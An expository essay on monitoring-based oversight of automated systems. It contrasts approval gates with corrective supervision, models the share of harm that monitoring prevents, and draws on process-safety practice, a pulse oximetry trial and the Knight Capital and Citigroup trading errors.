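# Monitoring-based oversight of automated systems: when supervision from outside is a strong control and when it is weak

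## What monitoring from outside means

Many automated systems act on their own while people watch them from outside. In a bank's payment system, for example, software checks each transfer against a balance and a set of rules and sends it on, usually without anyone looking at it. Other software compares transfers with what the bank expects of each customer and raises an alert when something looks odd, such as a dormant account that suddenly receives forty transfers. Analysts review the alerts, often after the money has moved.

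FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual that a council of US financial regulators publishes to help bank examiners apply the Bank Secrecy Act, lists five components of a sound monitoring and reporting system: identifying unusual activity through alerts or other means, managing alerts, deciding whether to report, filing suspicious activity reports, and continuing to monitor if the activity goes on. None of these stops a payment, so a bank could do all five well and still send every suspicious transfer. Other staff in the same bank may be able to hold a transfer or call it back, and their screens and queues may look much the same to a visitor.

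### Gates and switches

In monitoring-based oversight, the system acts by default, and a supervisor outside it may correct or stop it. The supervisor is the person or team whose job is to watch the system and intervene. With an approval gate, by contrast, the system cannot proceed until a person agrees.

People often call both arrangements "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person in the loop prevents unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person's responses help train the model.

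In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the picture of a loop with a causal distinction. A decision process's default chain is the path it follows when nobody outside it intervenes. If the process has no path to an output without a person's contribution, that person is "in the loop", and the role is constitutive. If every default path produces an output without the person, but the person could step in to prevent, modify or override it, the person is "on the loop", and the role is corrective. They compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

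An older and influential scale, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, ranks automation by how much authority the machine has. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Level 6 is one step higher on the scale, but Baum and Laux see it as a different kind of role for the human. If a bank's payment approver falls ill, payments back up within hours, whereas a payment system whose supervisor falls ill keeps running unwatched, possibly with no sign that anything has changed.

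Gates are not necessarily safer. Baum and Laux argue that someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any of them is not an overseer at all, and they read the EU AI Act's human oversight duty as requiring a real ability to make corrections. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), who get so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to them.

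Users also often stop approving each action when the software lets them. Claude Code, a programming agent, asks for approval of each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is plausible. But the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures are evidence that users were still watching, but they give little indication of how many harmful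 actions those users would have caught.

### Before, during and after the decision

Baum and Laux distinguish three timings of corrective supervision. In the synchronous form, the supervisor watches the system work and can change the decision at hand, as when an analyst stops a transfer before it goes out. In the asynchronous form, the supervisor reads logs or audits after the event and can change only what the system does next, for instance by tightening a rule in response to last week's alerts. In the anticipatory form, the supervisor sets bounds in advance, such as a ceiling on unattended transfers. When the machinery enforces such a bound before an action takes effect, the bound is a preventive limit. Setting it counts as supervision only if someone can observe the live system's behavior and revise the bound; otherwise, it is a design choice.

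The synchronous form differs from the asynchronous one in that a correction can arrive before the decision takes effect, however long the review takes. Baum and Laux therefore class a batch of decisions that waits for periodic review before release as "synchronous with latency". But if the batch cannot go out until the reviewer signs, the review meets their own definition of a gate. It is corrective only if the batch goes out on schedule when the reviewer does nothing.

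One person can hold several of these roles at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a synchronous supervisor of the route. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person who can adjust its trigger distance has anticipatory influence over it.

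Much real supervision is asynchronous. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people overseeing an AI system in less critical work, applies the scheme to its own setting and classifies the oversight as asynchronous because the review was periodic. Looser terms obscure when supervision happens. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person "over the loop" as both setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance, so the term covers influence both before and after the decision.

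### What the supervisor sees

A dashboard displays current or aggregate measures of what the system is doing. In an example from Baum and Laux, the operator of a warehouse robot fleet watches aggregate metrics and camera feeds and steps in when they judge that the situation in the warehouse requires it. Because such a display doesn't prompt the supervisor for a decision, they have to notice problems themselves, and totals can hide many of these. For example, a thousand misdirected payments of ordinary size may leave the volume, value and rejection rate unchanged. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable use for dashboards in its radiology example, where they summarise error trends for clinical safety officers while a radiologist corrects individual reports.

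An alert queue is a list of events that a rule or model has flagged for someone to examine. The supervisor opens one item at a time, looks at its history, and closes it or passes it on. The rule or model determines which events the supervisor sees, so FFIEC tells examiners to ask whether the filtering criteria are reasonable, whether someone independent has validated the programming, and whether staff review the results in time.

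Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people look for cues that something is wrong and act once they have enough evidence. The possible errors are false alarms, which are alerts when nothing is wrong, and misses, which are failures to alert when something is. The number of each depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the harm is present. If one payment in ten thousand is fraudulent, a rule that wrongly flags only one legitimate payment in a hundred will raise about a hundred false alarms for every actual fraud. Part of the problem is that rules tend to flag rare cases, while the supervisor wants to find harmful ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* requires on-the-loop monitoring to have a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

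In exception review, a person examines only the cases that a rule or model marks as unusual or uncertain. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common version for AI agents, in which the agent runs until it meets a trigger, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or confidence below a threshold, then halts and asks. The reviewer gets a whole case and time to think about it, but never sees the cases in which the model was confident and wrong.

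No supervisor can see everything from a single position. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one command. Each position also adds its own delay and workload.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a transfer goes out in ten minutes unless an analyst vetoes it. This oversight is corrective even during those ten minutes, because the transfer goes out if the analyst does nothing. If doing nothing cancelled the transfer instead, the same screen and countdown would be an approval gate. Once the transfer has gone out, the analyst can only try to recover the money or change the rules for the next one. If the window is too short for anyone to understand the case, the analyst has no real chance to veto the transfer, much as a person has no real chance to correct emergency braking.

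When a bank holds flagged payments and lets the others pass, the process as a whole fits neither of Baum and Laux's definitions if the output in question is a completed payment. The analyst is not necessary for every payment, since most go through alone, but the default chain does not complete every payment either, since the flagged ones stop. The process can be divided, as Baum and Laux do for the car. The analyst is an approval gate for held payments and at most a corrective supervisor, often only an asynchronous one, for the rest. "Human approval of payments" therefore describes only the held payments. The flagging rule determines which payments are held, so a fraud that the rule misses never reaches the gate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a layered design of this sort, with approval above a set value or for vulnerable people and monitoring elsewhere.

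A supervisor may watch all day and rightly do nothing. Baum and Laux accept that this makes no causal difference to any output, but argue that it still matters because the supervisor would have prevented a defective one. They reserve the term "human overseer" for someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared, and who is in a position to monitor consciously and intervene to reduce the risk substantially. Such monitoring is hard to verify because the records of a shift without faults can be identical whether the supervisor was alert or distracted. The difference will show only when a fault occurs or is staged.

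### A rival vocabulary: control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, classify the same activities by purpose. They define control as operational, taking place before or during the system's action, and aimed at preventing failure. Oversight takes place after the event or belongs to policy and governance, and it detects failures, remedies them or creates incentives to avoid them. They call the two together "supervision". They also recognise preventive oversight, such as an anomaly alert that summons a person, but insist that it requires an available control.

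The table applies both schemes to arrangements a bank might have.

| Arrangement | Constitutive or corrective? | Control or oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee must approve each payment | Constitutive | Control |
| Staff watch payments live and can stop one | Corrective, during the decision | Oversight, which uses a control when staff step in |
| A manager sets a payment ceiling and can revise it | Corrective, in advance | Control |
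| A person can shut the system down | Corrective | Control |
| Analysts review last week's log | Corrective, after the decision | Oversight |
| Testers attack the system before launch | Outside the scheme, which covers systems in operation | Oversight |
| The bank is liable for customers' losses | Outside the scheme | Oversight |

Baum and Laux disagree most sharply with Manheim and Homewood about the ceiling and the shutdown. Baum and Laux see a person outside the process who can change what it would otherwise do, while Manheim and Homewood see prevention, and therefore control. Both schemes also depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. In an example from Manheim and Homewood, a factory line with a quality inspector is either an automated line under oversight or one larger system with a human in the loop. They let management choose, provided that it states how the supervision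 works. That is generous, since a firm could pick whichever description sounds safer. Asking what happens to the product if the inspector stays at home is probably the better test for sorting real installations, because the answer is harder to misrepresent. Manheim and Homewood's scheme is better at preventing a different mistake, which is counting an alert as protection when there is no response for it to trigger.

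Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify arrangements differently from both schemes, by how far the person's answer can shape the result. If the person can only let the process finish or halt it, they call the arrangement "trivial monitoring", even if the process needs the person's sign-off. Their example is a route planner that offers one route, which the driver can accept or reject. Baum and Laux's definition would make that driver a gate. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the power to stop a process may be crucial for safety, even on its own. But a supervisor with only that power can't correct a wrong payment, only prevent it.

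### From fault to repair

Monitoring can prevent harm only if a sequence of events finishes in time. A fault occurs and produces a signal, someone detects the signal and recognises the fault, someone decides what to do, an intervention takes effect, and repair follows. The middle of this sequence matches the loop in Gaube and colleagues, where overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide whether to intervene, and do so if they judge it necessary.

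Suppose a faulty update at 9:00 makes the bank pay every invoice twice. The total on the dashboard starts to look high at 9:20. An analyst realises what is happening at 9:50, a manager agrees to halt payments at 10:10, and the halt takes effect at 10:15. But by 10:00, recipients have withdrawn enough of the money to cause the bank a serious loss. The detection delay, from the start of the fault to its recognition, is 50 minutes. The time budget, from the start of the fault to the point when serious harm can no longer be prevented, is 60 minutes. The analyst recognises the fault within the time budget, but the halt takes effect 15 minutes too late.

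A late intervention can sometimes still repair the harm. Manheim and Homewood note that banks catch some frauds only after the payment but early enough to reverse it. Still, failure at one step can make success at all the others useless, which is why the simple metric they suggest multiplies the rates of coverage, detection and remediation.

Four conditions, each a matter of degree, largely determine whether the sequence can finish in time and whether anyone can learn from it afterwards. Boundedness means that limits restrict both what the system can do and the harm it can cause before anyone reacts. Measurability means that harm produces a valid, visible and early signal. Auditability means that an independent person can reconstruct from records what the system did and why. Interruptibility means that a supervisor can stop or override the system in time and without causing new harm.

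## How to measure the protection that monitoring gives

A strong control stops a large share of harm before it happens. Gaube and colleagues similarly define human oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

### Four probabilities

Monitoring stops a harmful event only if it covers the event, someone detects the event, the response comes within the time budget, and the intervention works. The share of harm prevented is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on success at the steps before it:

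share prevented = P(covered) × P(detected, if covered) × P(in time, if detected) × P(works, if in time)

Suppose a bank's monitoring covers 95% of harmful payments and detects 80% of those. Staff respond in time to 60% of the detected payments, and a timely response works 90% of the time. Monitoring then prevents about 41% of the harm (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.90 ≈ 0.41), which is less than the four figures might suggest separately. The other 59% still happens, so monitoring reduces harm by a factor of about 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.59).

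A tenfold cut needs a product of 0.90, so the four factors must average about 0.97. A hundredfold cut needs an average above 0.997.

The weakest factor limits how much monitoring can reduce harm. If the bank made coverage, detection and intervention perfect but still responded in time to only 60% of cases, it would cut harm by a factor of 2.5. It would do slightly better by leaving those three alone and raising timeliness from 0.60 to 0.90. This is a reason to split the remediation term in Manheim and Homewood's suggested metric into timeliness and intervention, because a slow team and a faulty stop button need different repairs. They offer the metric for situations where no other quantitative method exists, and call the measurement of oversight rudimentary.

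The formula's probabilities give a share of harm only if each event is weighted by the damage it would do. A team that stops 99 misdirected payments of $1,000 and misses one of $1 million has stopped 99% of the events but about 9% of the harm. Interventions also do damage, such as blocking a legitimate payment on the day a customer's rent is due. The formula leaves this out, so whoever uses it has to subtract that damage from the result.

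### Harm that grows by the minute

The product treats each event as either prevented or not. Many faults instead do damage continuously until someone stops them, and for these a second formula is more useful:

loss = rate of loss × (detection delay + response time + stopping time)

For the faulty update that doubled the bank's payments, these three times were 50, 20 and 5 minutes. If the fault cost $2,000 a minute, the total loss was $150,000. Detection delay accounted for $100,000 and stopping time for only $10,000, so faster detection could have saved far more than a faster stop button. A cap that halved the rate of payment would have saved $75,000 even if nobody had noticed the fault sooner. A trading program can lose far more each minute, so limiting its rate of loss may matter more than anything the supervisor does.

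The same formula gives the total time the bank has to detect a fault, respond and stop it. If the bank regards a loss of $120,000 as serious, it has 60 minutes at $2,000 a minute. This calculation assumes a steady rate of loss, which is often optimistic. If the fault spreads and the rate doubles every 15 minutes, more than half of the loss over 75 minutes falls in the last 15.

### What process engineers allow an operator

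Engineers have long done this kind of arithmetic to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at chemical plants, usually with layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). LOPA helps them decide how reliable a plant's automatic safety systems must be under IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces the LOPA annex from a 2000 draft of that standard, including a worked example.

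A team that includes an operator and a process engineer picks one hazardous event and one of its causes, and estimates how often the cause occurs. The team then lists the layers of protection between the cause and the harm and assigns each a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer fails when needed. Multiplying the frequency of the cause by all these probabilities gives the expected frequency of harm. If that exceeds what the company tolerates, the team looks first for a safer design and then for an additional automatic safety function.

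In the example, a reactor loses its cooling water and the pressure rises until a column ruptures and the escaping vapour catches fire. The plant had lost cooling once in 15 years, so the team assumes once in 10. It assigns a failure probability of 0.1 to each of four safeguards: the precautions against sparks, the control loop that cuts the steam, the operator who shuts off the steam when a low-flow alarm sounds, and the rule that keeps most people out of the area. It assigns 0.01 to a relief valve. Together these figures give one such event in ten million years, and an extra automatic shutoff lowers that to one in a billion years. No plant's records could confirm such a low frequency, and the estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that the layers fail independently.

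The operator contributes a factor of ten to the total reduction of a million before the extra shutoff, which is the usual credit. The draft annex lists a failure probability of 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm, 0.01 for a trained person who is not under stress, and 0.5 to 1.0 for a person under stress, who would therefore fail at least half the time. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also uses 0.1 as the typical figure. HSE's *Control systems* says 0.01 may be achievable, but only where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and continues to check them.

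Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* (updated in 2020), an alarm that is claimed to reduce risk by a factor of up to ten is a low-integrity safety function. If the claim is higher, the whole arrangement counts as a safety instrumented system, and inspectors use the British edition of IEC 61511 as their guide to good practice. The arrangement includes the sensor, the alarm, the operator and whatever the operator uses to act, such as a valve, and the protection fails if any of these fails. If the operator fails one time in ten, and the sensor and valve each fail one time in fifty, the whole chain fails about 14% of the time, so it reduces risk by less than a factor of ten.

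The credit also depends on whether the monitoring is independent of the cause of the fault. In the reactor example, the alarm counts as a layer because its flow sensor connects to a different controller from the one that regulates temperature. For a second cause, a failure of the steam control loop, the team removes that loop from the list of protections because it cannot protect the plant from its own failure. The expected frequency of harm before the extra shutoff then rises tenfold. A bank that lets its payment software calculate the totals on the fraud team's dashboard has the same problem, though it may be harder to see than a shared controller.

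The remaining condition is that the operator has enough time to respond. Process safety time is the interval between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if no safety function acts. The operator's time budget is shorter than this if the process keeps moving toward the hazard after the operator acts. Suppose a reactor would rupture 20 minutes after its cooling fails, and pressure keeps rising for 5 minutes after someone shuts off the steam. The time budget is then 15 minutes. If the alarm sounds at minute 8, the operator has 7 minutes to notice it, work out what is wrong and close the valve. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that estimates decision time and action time separately to check whether a credit of 0.1 is justified. INERIS, the French institute for industrial risks, also assesses human safety barriers for independence, feasibility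 and response time.

A relief valve does ten times better than an operator, but the Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, argues for one reason to give the operator some credit, which is that people can diagnose a false alarm and so prevent a needless shutdown. This is an advantage, particularly where stopping is itself expensive or dangerous. But where the consequences are bad enough, investigators have wanted more than an attentive operator. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* recounts that, after the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, the investigation board recommended a high-integrity system to prevent tanks from overfilling.

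The factor of ten is therefore a generous benchmark for ordinary monitoring. It applies to a specific alarm with a written response. Under HSE's guidance, that response should be simple, obvious and the same every time, and companies should train operators in it and verify their workload. An analyst with a queue of assorted alerts, each of which might mean several things, has none of these advantages. Without evidence to the contrary, we should not assume that the analyst provides a tenfold reduction.

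### A monitor in a randomised trial

Most of the figures in LOPA rest on convention and expert judgment, because few plants would disconnect alarms at random to measure their effect. Anaesthetists have run a roughly similar experiment with the pulse oximeter, which shines light through the skin to measure how much oxygen the blood is carrying, so that staff can notice a shortage before it does damage. In Denmark, Moller and colleagues (1993) randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to monitoring with or without an oximeter, during the operation and in the recovery room.

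*Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covers this trial and four smaller ones. In the Danish trial, staff diagnosed an oxygen shortage in 7.9% of the patients with an oximeter and 0.4% of those without. If shortages were about equally common in both groups, staff without the device recognised only about one case in twenty. Staff also acted on what they saw. In the recovery room, more of the monitored patients received oxygen at a high flow rate (6.5%, against 2.8% of the others) and naloxone, a drug that reverses the effect of opioids on breathing.

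Yet 10% of the monitored patients later had complications, compared with 9.4% of the unmonitored ones. The hospital death rates were 1.1% and 1.0%, respectively, so neither comparison suggests a benefit from monitoring.

The oximeter did more than produce diagnoses. Two of the smaller trials attached oximeters to everyone but hid the control group's readings from staff, which allowed a fair comparison of how often oxygen shortages occurred. In one of them, shortages in the recovery room were 1.5 to 3 times less common when staff could see the readings. Detection, response and intervention all seem to have worked for oxygen. However, Pedersen and colleagues conclude that raising oxygen from marginal to satisfactory levels probably makes no difference to outcomes. In terms of the product formula, the monitor had a high probability of detecting the signal, but the signal may have covered only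 a small part of the harm that patients care about.

The trial had enough patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complications from 9.5% to 8%. The result is somewhat more informative. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a 95% interval for the effect of monitoring from 0.2 percentage points fewer complications to 1.4 points more. The true interval is wider because the trial mostly randomised whole operating theatres rather than individual patients, but a large overall fall in complications is still hard to reconcile with these numbers.

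The trial by Moller and colleagues was too small to show whether monitoring prevents rare disasters. The investigators classified only seven deaths as possibly related to anaesthesia, three with an oximeter and four without. Even a count of none against four would have been weak evidence that monitoring prevents such deaths, because chance alone would put all four in the same group about one time in eight. A trial would need roughly 120,000 patients in each group, about twelve times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of these deaths. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries*, a cost-effectiveness analysis, criticises all the randomised trials for lacking the power to detect an effect on deaths around surgery.

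Monitoring may have a narrower benefit. Staff in the Danish trial recorded myocardial ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, in 12 monitored patients and 26 unmonitored ones, but the trial compared so many outcomes that this difference could be luck. A later trial of 1,219 patients recovering from heart and chest surgery found no clear difference in how many went back to intensive care (6.7% of monitored patients and 8.5% of the others). But only 8 of 589 monitored patients went back for lung problems, which an oximeter might help with, compared with 27 of 630 unmonitored patients. Ward staff knew who had a monitor when they decided on transfers, which weakens this evidence. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the many patients who would have done well anyway may hide a benefit to the few.

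Still, 18% of the anaesthetists in the Danish trial reported at least one case in which an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event or complication, and 80% felt more secure with one. They may be right about individual cases, since a few rescues among 20,000 patients would not show in the totals. But supervisors who catch a problem never learn what would have happened if they hadn't, so their feeling of security is poor evidence that monitoring gives protection.

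The trial also measured what an oximeter adds when a trained anaesthetist is already watching the patient, in a country with high standards of care. Pedersen and colleagues think the device might help more where care is worse. Any figure for the protection that monitoring gives likewise depends on the existing arrangement it is compared with. A dashboard will look far better compared with nobody watching than with competent staff on the floor.

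### Can anyone know the four numbers?

The product formula holds whether or not the four factors are independent, because each probability is conditional on the steps before it. A sceptic could still object that nobody knows the factors' values. If a company measures them separately, under different conditions, and multiplies the results, the product can be misleading. For example, it might time its analysts on a quiet afternoon and then apply that figure to a major fault, which sets off hundreds of alerts at once. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* treats such alarm floods, and nuisance alarms, as influences on an operator's dependability.

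Because the factors depend on each other, improving one can also make another worse. Suppose the bank lowers its threshold for raising alerts, and detection rises from 0.80 to 0.90. The queue grows, and staff now respond in time to 45% of the cases they detect instead of 60%. The product falls from 0.41 to 0.35, so the bank prevents fewer cases even though it detects more.

The objection is stronger when several layers of protection are used in series. If one reviewer misses 20% of faults and a second independently misses 20%, together they miss 4%. If they overlook the same faults, the second adds nothing. Similarly, monitoring software adds no protection against a flaw it shares with the system it watches. Manheim and Homewood distinguish the errors of a fallible reviewer, which further review can catch, from errors that come from a lack of understanding, which it can't. The Process Improvement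 Institute (2017) describes LOPA as also heavily dependent on complete independence between safeguards. Where independence is incomplete, the institute recommends more laborious methods such as fault trees, which map how failures combine.

Each part of the formula calls for a different method of estimation. One method is to seed faults, which means planting harmless errors of known type and number among the real cases and counting how many the supervisors find. This gives a detection rate, which ordinary records can't provide because they don't show the total number of errors. A precise estimate takes many faults. If a team finds 16 out of 20, its true rate could plausibly be between about 56% and 94%. To demonstrate a rate of at least 97% with 95% confidence, it would have to find about 100 in a row. Seeding also doesn't measure coverage, because people can plant only the errors they have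 thought of.

Drills are better for measuring timeliness and whether the intervention works, since people have to find the right screen, reach a manager and halt something. But they tend to make monitoring look more effective than it is. The Process Improvement Institute (2011) points out that operators at chemical plants are almost always busy with other tasks when an alarm sounds, and that no one can predict what state the rest of the process will be in. An announced drill with a rested team removes both difficulties. Companies should run some drills unannounced, at busy times, and time them from the start of the fault rather than from the alert.

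Incident records describe real faults, but only those that someone found. Manheim and Homewood warn that firms have an incentive not to look hard for failures, and that detection can come very late. Independent auditors can partly correct for this by examining a random sample of cases without seeing the alerts. If they find 25 harmful payments and the monitoring had caught 15 of them, it detects roughly 60%. This estimate will be too high if the auditors and the monitoring miss the same faults.

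None of these methods will establish that a factor is 0.97 rather than 0.93, and Gaube and colleagues still list the evaluation of oversight among the field's open problems. But the decision often doesn't require that much accuracy. Suppose the bank can say only that coverage lies between 0.90 and 0.98, detection between 0.60 and 0.90, timeliness between 0.40 and 0.80, and the success of interventions between 0.80 and 0.97. The product then lies between 0.17 and 0.68, so monitoring cuts harm by a factor of between 1.2 and 3.2. If the bank needs a tenfold cut, even the most favourable figures fall well short.

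## Boundedness: limits on what the system can do before anyone reacts

People call a system "bounded" for different reasons. It may have a narrow task, such as paying approved invoices. Its operators may permit only certain actions, so that it can send a payment but can't open an account. Or a preventive limit may cap the loss it can cause in a given time, for instance by blocking payments beyond $50,000 an hour. A system can have a narrow task and few permitted actions and still lose money faster than anyone can respond, because neither restricts how often it acts. For example, when the faulty update made the bank's system pay every invoice twice, the system was still only doing its assigned task of paying invoices.

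In the loss formula, the cap limits the rate of loss, which largely determines how long the supervisor has to react. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule on automated trading, gives an example. Trading algorithms can place over 1,000 orders a second. Suppose one malfunctions and repeatedly orders 300 shares at $20 each. Each order is worth only $6,000, but a two-minute delay in detection lets through 120,000 of them, worth $720 million. Even a supervisor who noticed the malfunction and stopped the algorithm within ten seconds, which would be remarkably fast, would be too late to prevent $60 million in orders.

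### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. A Knight router called SMARS took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until the parent was filled. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied. The router still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that signalled to this code that a parent order was full, and did not retest the code.

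In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled.

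The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. This left Knight with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and a net short position of $3.15 billion in others, and it lost over $460 million on them. The loss averages about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes, or 5,000 times the rate in the bank example, although Knight built up the positions in that time and realised the loss later.

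The router had a narrow task and could do little except send orders. Its average trade that morning was about 100 shares, so a check on the size of each order would probably have let nearly all of them through.

Knight also had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. At the open, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to orders. They were using PMON, Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, which displayed positions after the trades, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when volumes were high. It also didn't show the limits, so anyone watching had to know them.

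The account held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from, and the router kept trading while they looked. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to run Power Peg as well.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. If the unwanted positions built up evenly, they passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic block on all further orders once these positions reached $500 million would have taken effect after about three and a half minutes, without anyone having to understand the fault first. If the loss was proportional to the positions, it would have been about $35 million. Knight already had automatic shutdowns of this general kind, but only for certain strategies of one trading group.

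### What the SEC requires before an order reaches the market

Rule 15c3-5, which Knight broke, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to have controls reasonably designed to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that appear erroneous because of their price or size, either singly or "over a short period of time", and orders that look like duplicates. The short-period provision matters most for a fault like Knight's, in which every order was small.

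Other controls must block orders that fail regulatory requirements that apply before entry, stop people from trading securities they are barred from trading, and keep unauthorised people off the system. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so a customer cannot loosen them. It must also review all the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

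The SEC concluded that these risks require controls that apply before the trade. Exchanges can pause trading in a share, but only after the orders have arrived. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the rule covers orders that a person types as well as those that a computer generates. A floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it by hand may rely on manual checks, but the checks must be automatic if an electronic system helps carry out the trade.

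SEC staff let brokers set each threshold but expect them to be able to show how it meaningfully limits exposure. A firm can therefore appear to satisfy the rule even if its limits almost never take effect or are missing where they matter. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. Its assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, its first enforcement action under the rule.

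### Citigroup's basket, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading business had several limits that stopped orders, as well as many warnings that did not. On a UK bank holiday, a trader there meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. This created a basket worth $444 billion. Another field should have shown this value, but its price feed was down and the software substituted a price of minus one, so the trader saw "-58,000,000", which looked right.

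The order-entry system had hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and soft blocks, which are warnings a trader can dismiss. According to the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), both kinds appeared in a single pop-up with 711 messages, 65 of them for hard blocks. Only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. One soft block applied to any basket worth over $100 million, but because of the missing price data, its message stated only that the value could not be found. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings at once, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that showed the correct value of what remained, about $196 billion.

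The table shows the basket's path through Citigroup's systems. The figures come from the *Final Notice* (2024) that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued on the same day.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered them | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped them at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
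| The trading system suspended them after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| They were still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Exchanges executed them, mostly in part | 283 | $1.4 billion |

Only 0.3% of the basket was sold, but that was still about 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. A main European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

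The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket, but the warnings in the same pop-up stopped none of it. A dismissible warning works only if someone reads it, understands it and chooses to stop, which is unlikely when 711 appear at once. Like Knight, Citigroup had the right kind of limit in the wrong place. Since 2013 its New York desk had used the most useful hard block, one that cancelled any basket above a total value ($4 billion in 2022), but the firm never extended it to London.

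Another limit helped, although it wasn't designed to guard against errors. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads an order over the day to trade near the average price, so sales went through at about $100 million a minute. That left some time for a person to notice the error.

But the people assigned to monitor such orders did not notice the error. The desk that normally watched them was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the error appeared. The covering desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders within six seconds and escalated none of them. While the market fell, its staff called trading desks and read the newswires to find out why. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four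 hours later when nobody replied.

### Releasing software in stages

The limits at Citigroup applied to particular quantities, such as the value of an order. A software company can release a new version to a few users first, which limits the harm even from faults it did not anticipate. If error rates in that group look normal, the company extends the release to larger groups, often called rings. If a measure crosses a threshold, software automatically restores the old version.

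Suppose an app handles 10,000 payments a minute and a new version charges every customer twice. Automatic rollback takes effect ten minutes after release. By then, 100,000 payments have gone wrong if all users have the new version, but only 1,000 if 1% of users have it. At 1%, the fault would take 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, to do as much damage as it does in ten minutes at full release. Combining a limited release with automatic rollback is a strong form of oversight because people set the thresholds beforehand and nobody has to react quickly when a fault appears.

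A small ring can easily miss rare faults. If the new version fails on one payment in 10,000, a failure will occur in the first ring about every 100 minutes, so an hour's trial will probably show none. A run of 6,000 payments without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 2,000. The company therefore needs to keep watching for failures as the rings grow.

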